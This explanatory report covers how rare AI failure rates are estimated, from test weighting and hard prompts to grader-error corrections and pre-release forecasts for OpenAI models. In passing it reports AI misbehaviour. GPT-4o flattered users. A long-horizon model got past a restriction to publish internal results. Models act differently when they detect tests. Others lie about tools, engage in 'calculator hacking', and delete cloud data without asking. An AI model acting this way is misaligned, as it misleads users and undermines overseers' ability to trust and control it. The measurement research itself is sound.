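If all the weights are equal, this is the number of queries. The table applies it to four test sets of 1,000 queries, for a deployment in which 0.1% of queries are hostile, and assumes that no query fails.

| Hostile tests | Ordinary tests | Weight of an ordinary test | Effective sample size | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 2 | 501 | 0.6% |
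| 900 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 3% |
| 990 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 26% |

In the bottom row, 990 of the 1,000 queries contribute almost nothing to the estimate. (The effective sample size is only a rough guide, since it treats the result of every query as equally variable.)

Weighting cannot cover a query type that is absent from the test set, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by its share of the test set, which is zero. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues apply to answers has the same limit. A developer who ignores the missing type and reweights the rest assumes that the missing type fails at the average rate of the others.

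Without that assumption, the missing type of query could add anything from zero to its full share of use to the overall failure rate. For example, media requests make up about 7.8% of ChatGPT messages. If a test set contained none, a developer could test a million text queries without a failure, and the overall failure rate could still be as high as 7.8%.

### Hard prompts and real conversations

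OpenAI has published both kinds of failure rate for the same models. In its "Challenging Prompts" tests, it uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set the results beside failure rates in ChatGPT conversations. These are the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of failure | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
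|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The ratio between the middle and right-hand columns varies too much for a single conversion factor to work. The hard-prompt rate is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. In the bottom two rows, the hard prompts produced no failures, but real users got some. The two rates can also move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use.

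Weighting by broad type would not fix this, because the hard prompts are also unusual within their type. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and reports that an updated GPT-5 model gave a compliant answer in 91% of hard test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying 0.05% by the 9% failure rate gives 45 bad answers per million messages, or about 117,000 a day at mid-2025 volume, but this assumes that every message with signs of suicidal thoughts is as difficult as the test cases. OpenAI warns that the test's error rates don't represent average traffic, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that its newer mental health tests were built around cases that its existing models handled badly. To estimate the rate of bad answers this way, the developer would need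 a random sample of the messages within each type.

### New uses

Even a representative test set goes out of date as usage changes. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. A developer who still used the 2024 shares in June 2025 would have given work queries a weight of 47%, when they made up only 27% of messages.

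Changes in queries over a few months may affect failure rates only modestly. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations from its own release period and others from the time of GPT-5.2, a few months earlier. No category's failure rate differed between the two sets by more than a factor of about 2.5. They also found that a typical category's failure rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt.

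Older conversations gave less accurate estimates. Estimates based on WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Age is probably not the only reason, since WildChat's users had volunteered to publish their chats in return for free access. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results cover only gradual change. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, old conversations will contain few attempts to use that ability.

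### A live trial that looked good

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway.

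The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of queries, generally looked good. The small number of users who received the update in a live trial also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and completed the release on Friday, 25 April. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

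The live trial used queries from real users, so a mismatch in queries can't be the whole explanation. The trial measured approval, such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between two answers, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings when training the update, so the trial partly tested whether that training had worked. A trial a hundred times larger would have measured approval more precisely and probably led to the same decision.

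The mix of uses did matter in another way. OpenAI writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Sycophancy does more damage in such advice than in help with a spreadsheet. A short trial is also a poor test for harm that builds up over time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The statement reports 500 million weekly users, enough for a weekend of ordinary use to reveal the problem.

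### Users who adapt

The formula p = Σ w_s p_s treats the shares w_s and the failure rates p_s as separate quantities, but hostile users link them by trying different approaches, keeping the ones that work and telling others. The share of a query type therefore rises with its failure rate.

Suppose hostile queries come in 100 equally common kinds. The model fails once in 1,000 times on 99 of them and half the time on the last. A test with the same mix would give a failure rate of 0.6%. If half of the hostile users then switch to the kind that works best, the rate rises to 25%, though the model hasn't changed. A developer who fixes that weakness can't assume that the old mix will return, because the same users will look for another.

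Persistence alone can draw unsafe replies from a model. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three small open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. One copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, and another copy answered. One goal involved specialist medical advice and the other involved weapons. An automatic classifier judged 85% to 100% of the first replies safe, depending on the model and the goal. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st.

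Later in the conversations, the model's replies continued to get worse even though the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, so a more aggressive user doesn't fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely because they stay in the conversation. They also note that a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful goal. The study used only two goals and one classifier, so its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but a test of first replies alone would have missed most of these failures.

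### Long conversations and long tasks

Models can give unsafe replies even when users aren't trying to elicit them. *TAF-MED* (2026) describes 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves and asked for medical guidance. An automatic grader judged 26.4% of the first replies unsafe, 63.0% of the second and 53.1% of the third. It judged at least one reply unsafe in 71.6% of conversations.

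The simple formula for repeated attempts gives the wrong answer here. If every reply had an independent 26.4% risk of being unsafe, 60% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply, which is too low because the risk rises after the first reply. Using the three measured rates but still treating replies as independent gives 87%, which is too high because unsafe replies tend to occur in the same conversations. The developer therefore needs to grade whole conversations.

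Short tests can also rank models in the wrong order. One model in *TAF-MED* gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models that did well on single requests usually also did well in longer conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the sixth-place model on single requests came first in conversations, and the third-place model fell to eighth.

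OpenAI has seen the problem in ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it acknowledges that the safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations, so the decline isn't inevitable.

A developer may be able to measure these failures without simulating whole conversations. Williams and colleagues take real conversations of various lengths, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write only the next reply. In early experiments, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. The single-reply method covers long conversations in proportion to their use, but it can't show how users would respond to the new model.

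Agent tasks are harder to cover because they are still getting longer. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th-percentile length of an uninterrupted run grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, according to Anthropic data in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A test that stops after 25 minutes provides no evidence about whether the risk per minute stays constant after that.

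OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction in its working environment, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case it worked for an hour before it found a way past a restriction and published results that it had been told to share only within the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of failure. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents and concluded that a test should match the length of real tasks as well as their content.

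### Tests that models recognise

A test with the right questions at the right length can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the queries it classifies as real use and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 95% of test queries and 5% of real queries as tests, the measured failure rate is 0.145% and the rate in deployment is 0.955%, more than six times as high.

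Models can usually distinguish test queries from deployed ones. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. If recognising a test always changed the model's behaviour, at most 11 queries in a standard test of 1,000 would show how the model acts in real use, and no weighting of the queries could correct for that.

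But a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, and in 26.8% in another. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Even when a model's reasoning mentions being tested, the model may not behave differently.

The bias can also go either way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Most of the models in the investigation considered, in most runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. A model that believes nothing is real may take actions it would avoid on a live system, so the test would overestimate its misbehaviour. But the test would underestimate misbehaviour if the model behaves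 better than usual, as it may when it realises the test is about its alignment.

Models can also suspect a test during real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models with system prompts that described a real deployment still put the probability of being in a test at 15% to 55%. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised this estimate further. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If an odd task makes a model suspicious, the same task will do so in deployment, and the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake file system, is a more serious problem because real users don't have fake file systems.

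Using real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to real ChatGPT conversations, all three of their measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the values for actual use.

### Thresholds set on good photographs

Face recognition has the same problem. A system may pass its tests on well-lit police portraits and then receive blurred stills from a shop's security camera. The mix of queries also changes even if the cameras stay the same, because the photographs in the gallery get older every year.

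Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured what happens to a threshold chosen in advance. They used police portraits of 12,926 Black men, with two photographs of each in the gallery, and set the threshold so that the two kinds of error were equally common on good search photographs. Then they reduced the resolution of the search photographs. The table compares this fixed threshold with one chosen afresh for each level of quality:

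| Search photograph | Enrolled people accepted, fixed threshold | Strangers rejected, fixed threshold | Enrolled people accepted, new threshold | Strangers rejected, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 100% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 100% | 64.4% | 65.1% |

Poor photographs lower the scores of correct matches, so a threshold that suits good photographs rejects nearly everyone in poor ones. An operator who monitors only false positives would think the system had improved. Choosing a new threshold recovers much of the loss, but on the worst photographs the new threshold wrongly accepts about a third of strangers. Across all galleries and photographs in the study, the best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, mostly because of image quality.

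A small share of bad photographs can greatly raise the weighted average miss rate. If 90% of searches use good photographs, 8% use moderately degraded ones and 2% use the worst, the system misses 7.5% of enrolled people at the fixed threshold. A test with only good photographs would have predicted 0.2%. The rare types of photograph account for nearly all the misses, whereas in the earlier language model example the common type of query accounted for most of the uncertainty.

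As the gallery grows, the threshold needs the opposite adjustment. An operator who raises it to limit false positives will miss even more of the people in poor photographs.

Pangelinan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a threshold. Ten versions of a matching program, trained from different starting points, search the gallery, and the system accepts a match only if all ten pick the same person. On the worst photographs, it accepted a match for 28% to 46% of enrolled people, depending on the gallery, and at least 97% of those matches were correct. However, the galleries were about a thousand times smaller than NIST's largest, and in a larger gallery all ten may agree on the same lookalike more often.

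Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, predict whether a person is enrolled from the ranks of the best match's other photographs. If the match is right, these should also rank near the top. For Black men, a classifier based on these ranks was right in 97.7% of searches with good photographs and 93.3% with low-resolution ones, compared with about 71% for a standard threshold. With FaceNet, an older program, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 54.1%, barely better than guessing. But Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of degradation, so their results apply only to conditions that the operator has anticipated and can recognise when a photograph arrives.

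## How do grading mistakes distort a rare failure rate?

Testers rarely read a million answers to count the failures, so they use a grader, usually a second language model. Many published failure rates for deployed models also depend on one. The grader flags the answers it classifies as failures and passes the rest. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes.

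Even a grader with 99.9% specificity raises one false alarm per 1,000 acceptable answers. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, that is about ten false alarms for every actual failure.

### One real failure in twelve flags

Let p be the true failure rate and q the measured rate, meaning the share of answers that the grader flags. Flags come from both real failures and acceptable answers, so

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

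Suppose p is 0.01%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.9%. Then q is about 0.109%, eleven times the true rate. In a billion interactions the counts are:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable answers | 999,900 | 998,900,100 |

The grader produces about 1.1 million flags, and only one in twelve is real. The same grader does well when failures are common:

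| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.100% | 0.09% |

In the lower rows, almost all of the measured rate comes from the grader's false alarms. If a developer cut the model's true failure rate a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the measured rate would fall by only 8%. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million also takes 3 million tests with no failures, and this grader would flag about 3,000 of those answers even if the model never failed.

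In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the failure rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel. For this grader it is about 1%. When the true rate is higher, missed failures outnumber false alarms and the measured rate is too low. When the true rate is lower, the measured rate is too high.

Pinterest uses a language model every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They therefore write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, provided the model still catches enough violations. They also treat any sudden rise in the measured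 rate as suspect until they have checked the labels.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, the equation for q can be solved for p. Collecting the terms in p gives

q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to help doctors estimate how common a disease is. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that a flawless model would produce, and the denominator scales up what is left. In the example, 0.00109 − 0.001 leaves 0.00009, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.0001. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails if the grader flags good and bad answers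 equally often, because the denominator is then zero.

The correction matters most at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 grader that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The grader had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the formula leaves a measured rate of 20% unchanged but lowers one of 5% to 2.1%.

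At much lower rates, the result depends almost entirely on how well the developer knows the specificity. The table shows the corrected rate in the first example, where the true rate is 0.01% and the true specificity 99.9%, if the developer assumes a slightly different specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.066% |
| 99.91% | 0.021% |
| 99.90% | 0.010% |
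| 99.89% | −0.001% |
| 99.85% | −0.046% |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the grader's assumed false positive rate either doubles the estimated failure rate or makes it negative. An error in the assumed sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the developer assumes a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.010% to 0.011%.

Negative estimates are common in practice. Suppose people label 10,000 acceptable answers to measure the specificity. They should find about ten false alarms, but could easily find seven or thirteen by chance. If they find eleven or more, which happens 42% of the time, the corrected failure rate is negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists this as one of the estimator's two main problems. The other is that users treat sensitivity and specificity as known when both are estimates.

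Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. This biases the average upwards, because the overestimates stay in. With 10,000 labels in the example, the average estimate would be about twice the true rate. A zero would also mean that the labels can't separate the failures from the grader's mistakes, but it would look like evidence that failures are very rare.

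The same uncertainty affects a developer who only wants to show that the failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a limit on the measured rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. In the example, showing that p is below 0.02% would require q to be clearly below 0.118%, and q is actually 0.109%. Uncertainty about the specificity can easily exceed that gap. Feng and colleagues tested their method on much more common failures and warn that its approximations may be inaccurate for rare ones.

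### Using a small human sample to correct many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference skips the separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of m answers that the grader has also labelled, and the developer subtracts the grader's average error in that sample from its measured rate on the full set:

p̂ = q − (1/m) × Σ (grader's label − human label),

where a label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the grader flagged 11 of 10,000 sampled answers and people found one failure, the grader overcounted by 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is then 0.109% − 0.1%, or 0.009%.

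The method is unbiased but performs badly here because false alarms are ten times as common as failures, and each one in the human sample moves the estimate as much as a real failure would. The estimate has about ten times the variance of one based on a simple count of the failures people found, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

A tuned version, called PPI++, prevents this by giving the grader an adjustable weight, λ:

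p̂ = (human failure rate in the sample) + λ × (q − grader's rate in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. The best λ in the example is about 0.08, which makes the variance 7% lower than with human labels alone.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the same limit from two-stage sampling, in which the grader labels every answer and people label a random subset. Let R² be the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. People must still label at least 1 − R² times as many answers as they would without the grader, however many the grader labels. With an R² of 0.7, a study that would otherwise need 200 human labels needs 65 if the grader labels 2,000 answers, and can never need fewer than 60. In the rare-failure example, the grader agrees with people on 99.9% of answers because nearly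 every answer is acceptable, but R² is only 0.07.

### Reviewing flagged and passed answers separately

The grader is much more useful for choosing which answers people should read. It flags about 0.1% of the answers, and these include 90% of the failures, so reviewers can read a larger share of the flagged answers than of the rest. Both samples have to be random, with known probabilities. If reviewers read one in 1,000 flagged answers and one in 50,000 of the others, each failure they find counts as 1,000 failures in the first group and 50,000 in the second.

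The next table shows how many human labels each method needs to estimate the example's 0.01% failure rate to within 50%, with 95% confidence. The figures come from the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, and assume that machine labels are free.

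| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.9 million |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.6 million |
| Random sample, no grader | 154,000 |
| PPI++ | 142,000 |
| Separate samples of flagged and passed answers | 18,000 |

The bottom row assumes that the developer divides the labels optimally, which depends on error rates nobody knows in advance. It also doesn't show how much the two samples differ in precision. With the sampling rates above, reviewers would read about 1,090 flags and 20,000 passed answers from the billion interactions. From the sampled flags, they would estimate that roughly 72,000 to 108,000 of all 1.1 million flags are real failures. The sampled passed answers would probably contain no failures, but by the rule of three the grader could still have missed up to 150,000. The total would then be between about 70,000 and 260,000, a wide range but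 far better than the raw count of 1.1 million. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the failures that the grader missed.

Pinterest samples in a similar way. Its existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the system picks risky and widely seen items more often. Items without a score get a typical one, so every item has some chance of being picked, and the system divides by that chance when it calculates the rate. This corrects for the uneven sampling, but the labels still come from a language model and can be wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore check the model's labels against people's, and suggest applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false alarm rate is well above that threshold, at 92% of the measured rate.

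### How the corrections have performed

Published tests mostly involve common outcomes, and even for these the results are mixed. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With 200 human labels, their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw score almost never did. But they also measured seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone.

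Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for a tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for the share of votes a model won were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they contained almost no information. The PPI++ intervals were much narrower, at 0.27 to 0.30, but a simple 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have a similar width, roughly 0.25.

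Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of grader and graded model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For only six pairs, calibrating the grader would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would take four times as many human labels as checking a random sample. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, using a grader would not save labels for any pair. The comparison favours the graders because it ignores the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate them on.

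Calibrating the grader once and reusing the result for later models saves labels, but it can lead to wrong conclusions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on MMLU-Pro biology questions, two graders were much better at separating right from wrong answers for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using a shared calibration gave high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate.

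For rare failures, a much smaller change would be enough. Suppose a new model fails as often as the old one, but its style lowers the grader's specificity from 99.9% to 99.85%. A developer who reuses the old calibration would report that the failure rate had risen from 0.010% to 0.066%.

Even a fresh calibration may leave wide intervals around the corrected rates. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police logs, people reviewed 250 of the 3,850 text segments that a model had labelled. The model's raw labels overstated how common all four kinds of vulnerability were, and the corrected intervals were widest for the rarer kinds.

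### Failures the grader was never built to see

All of these corrections assume that the grader usually catches the kind of failure it missed. But it consistently misses some kinds of failure because nobody thought to have it check for them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

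The grader scored only whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found fit none of these categories, including phantom items in the cart and mishandled allergies. In 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations, but it scored 113 of them as brand-voice problems. The final check did not use the scores and depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules.

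If the grader flags nothing, q is zero, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only independent human data can then give any information about the true rate. Their conversations came from a test generator that favoured difficult cases, so the exact share of missed defects may not apply to ordinary customers' conversations.

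Missed failures can be harder to notice when the grader does flag some answers. Suppose the model in the earlier example also has a second kind of failure, in 0.05% of answers, that the grader has no category for. That adds 500,000 failures per billion answers but hardly any flags. Reviewers could read all 1.1 million flagged answers and still find only about 90,000 failures. If they measured the grader's sensitivity on known kinds of failure, they would get 90%, although it now catches only about 15% of all failures. But a random sample of 20,000 passed answers would contain about ten failures of the second kind.

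Medical researchers call this verification bias. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test, so cases that every test misses go uncounted. Adding a second grader helps only if it misses different failures from the first. Comparing graders can't reveal the failures they all miss, and the same limit applies to comparing the three matching programs in India's identity database.

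People who read the answers the grader passed must also look for anything wrong, rather than fill in the grader's form. They make mistakes too. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight. When failures are rare, even a few false alarms by reviewers can inflate the measured rate. If reviewers wrongly reject one acceptable answer in 10,000, a true failure rate of 0.01% looks like 0.02%. A second person should therefore check every failure that the first one reports.

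A random audit can still miss an unknown kind of failure if it is rare enough. A failure that affects one answer in a million would occur 1,000 times in a billion answers, but a sample of 20,000 passed answers would have only a 2% chance of including it.

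## Do failure rates in deployment match those measured beforehand?

A live failure rate is a fair check on a forecast if somebody recorded the forecast before seeing the outcome, the number of uses is known, and failure is defined the same way before and after release. Very little published evidence on AI systems meets all three conditions. In the study that comes closest, by OpenAI, most forecasts were within a factor of two of the live rate, but one was wrong by a factor of 21.

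### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

In that study, Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, based on its replies in about 200,000 conversations from when its predecessor, GPT-5.2, was in use. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

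The live rates come from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks after release. The same automatic grader labelled simulated and live replies, so a forecast can match the live rate even if the grader misjudges how often the model really fails. The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
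|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

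The median error across the 20 behaviours was a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the same figure for its forecasts across several GPT-5 models, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and in all five the live rate was higher. The errors partly cancel when the rates are added together. The 20 forecasts total about 1,220 cases per 100,000 replies and the live rates about 1,440, counting a reply twice if it showed two behaviours.

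Some forecasts also rested on very few cases. In 200,000 conversations, an extremism rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three replies, far short of the 30 that Doddington's rule requires. OpenAI says the method's limit is about one case in 200,000 messages. At 4.4 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 22,000 times daily.

### Was the simulation better than copying the old rates?

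Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast that takes much less work, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. They scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, so the study did not support their main hypothesis.

The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. It was more accurate than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Its clearest success was forecasting that lying about tools would triple between the two models. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, and so cannot tell beforehand whether a forecast of a large change is a real warning or an error in the simulation. For calculator hacking, the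 simulation forecast a large fall, but the rate tripled.

Tests built from hard prompts predicted deployment rates less well than the simulation did. Over three releases, Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the live rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 cases, and the hard prompts did in seven. The simulation also predicted the size of the GPT-5.4 rates better than an estimate based on hard prompts in six of nine categories. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in their registered analysis. Correcting them weakened the evidence for this last result, raising the p-value of the comparison from 0.006 to 0.047.

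Most of the largest forecast errors came from the simulated environment. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in simulation to its own live conversations. A perfect simulation would produce misbehavior as often as the original replies contained it, but for the worst forecasts the rates differed. The researchers mainly suspect that this happened because they ran the model through different software from the live product, which they have since changed. That explanation is plausible, but it has yet to be tested on the next set of forecasts.

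OpenAI published one forecast at launch, in the GPT-5.4 system card, the safety document released with the model. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI expected the live rate to be lower because ChatGPT has further safeguards around the model, but the study later measured 63 per 100,000. The two figures may not cover quite the same traffic, since the study left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

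### The same forecast from old public chats

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use the old public chats in WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They compared the resulting failure rates with those OpenAI already had from live traffic, so this was a test in hindsight. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the live rate.

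Forecasts that are off by a factor of 11 can still distinguish common failures from rare ones, because the live rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. They are too imprecise for planning, since a forecast of 1,000 incidents could mean anywhere from 90 to 11,000. The errors were much larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

Calculator hacking was an exception. GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, did it about as often in the old chats as in live use. The users in those chats had been talking to much older models, so the fault evidently didn't depend on new kinds of query.

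### Forecasts for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had only the conversation to work from, a judge shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases. After the researchers also gave it the original run, a copy of the code and examples of earlier tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

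OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks that the company's staff had set. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 runs of GPT-6 Astra and 73 runs of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting only sampling error, the Astra rate is between 0.04% and 0.09%, so the improvement over Sol is well beyond what chance would explain.

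It is less certain that the 0.063% is a good forecast of the live rate. The judge took Astra's simulated runs for real only 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, which may explain part of the gap. A proper check would apply the same monitor to live Astra tasks of the same kind.

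### Hard tests and live improvements in mental health

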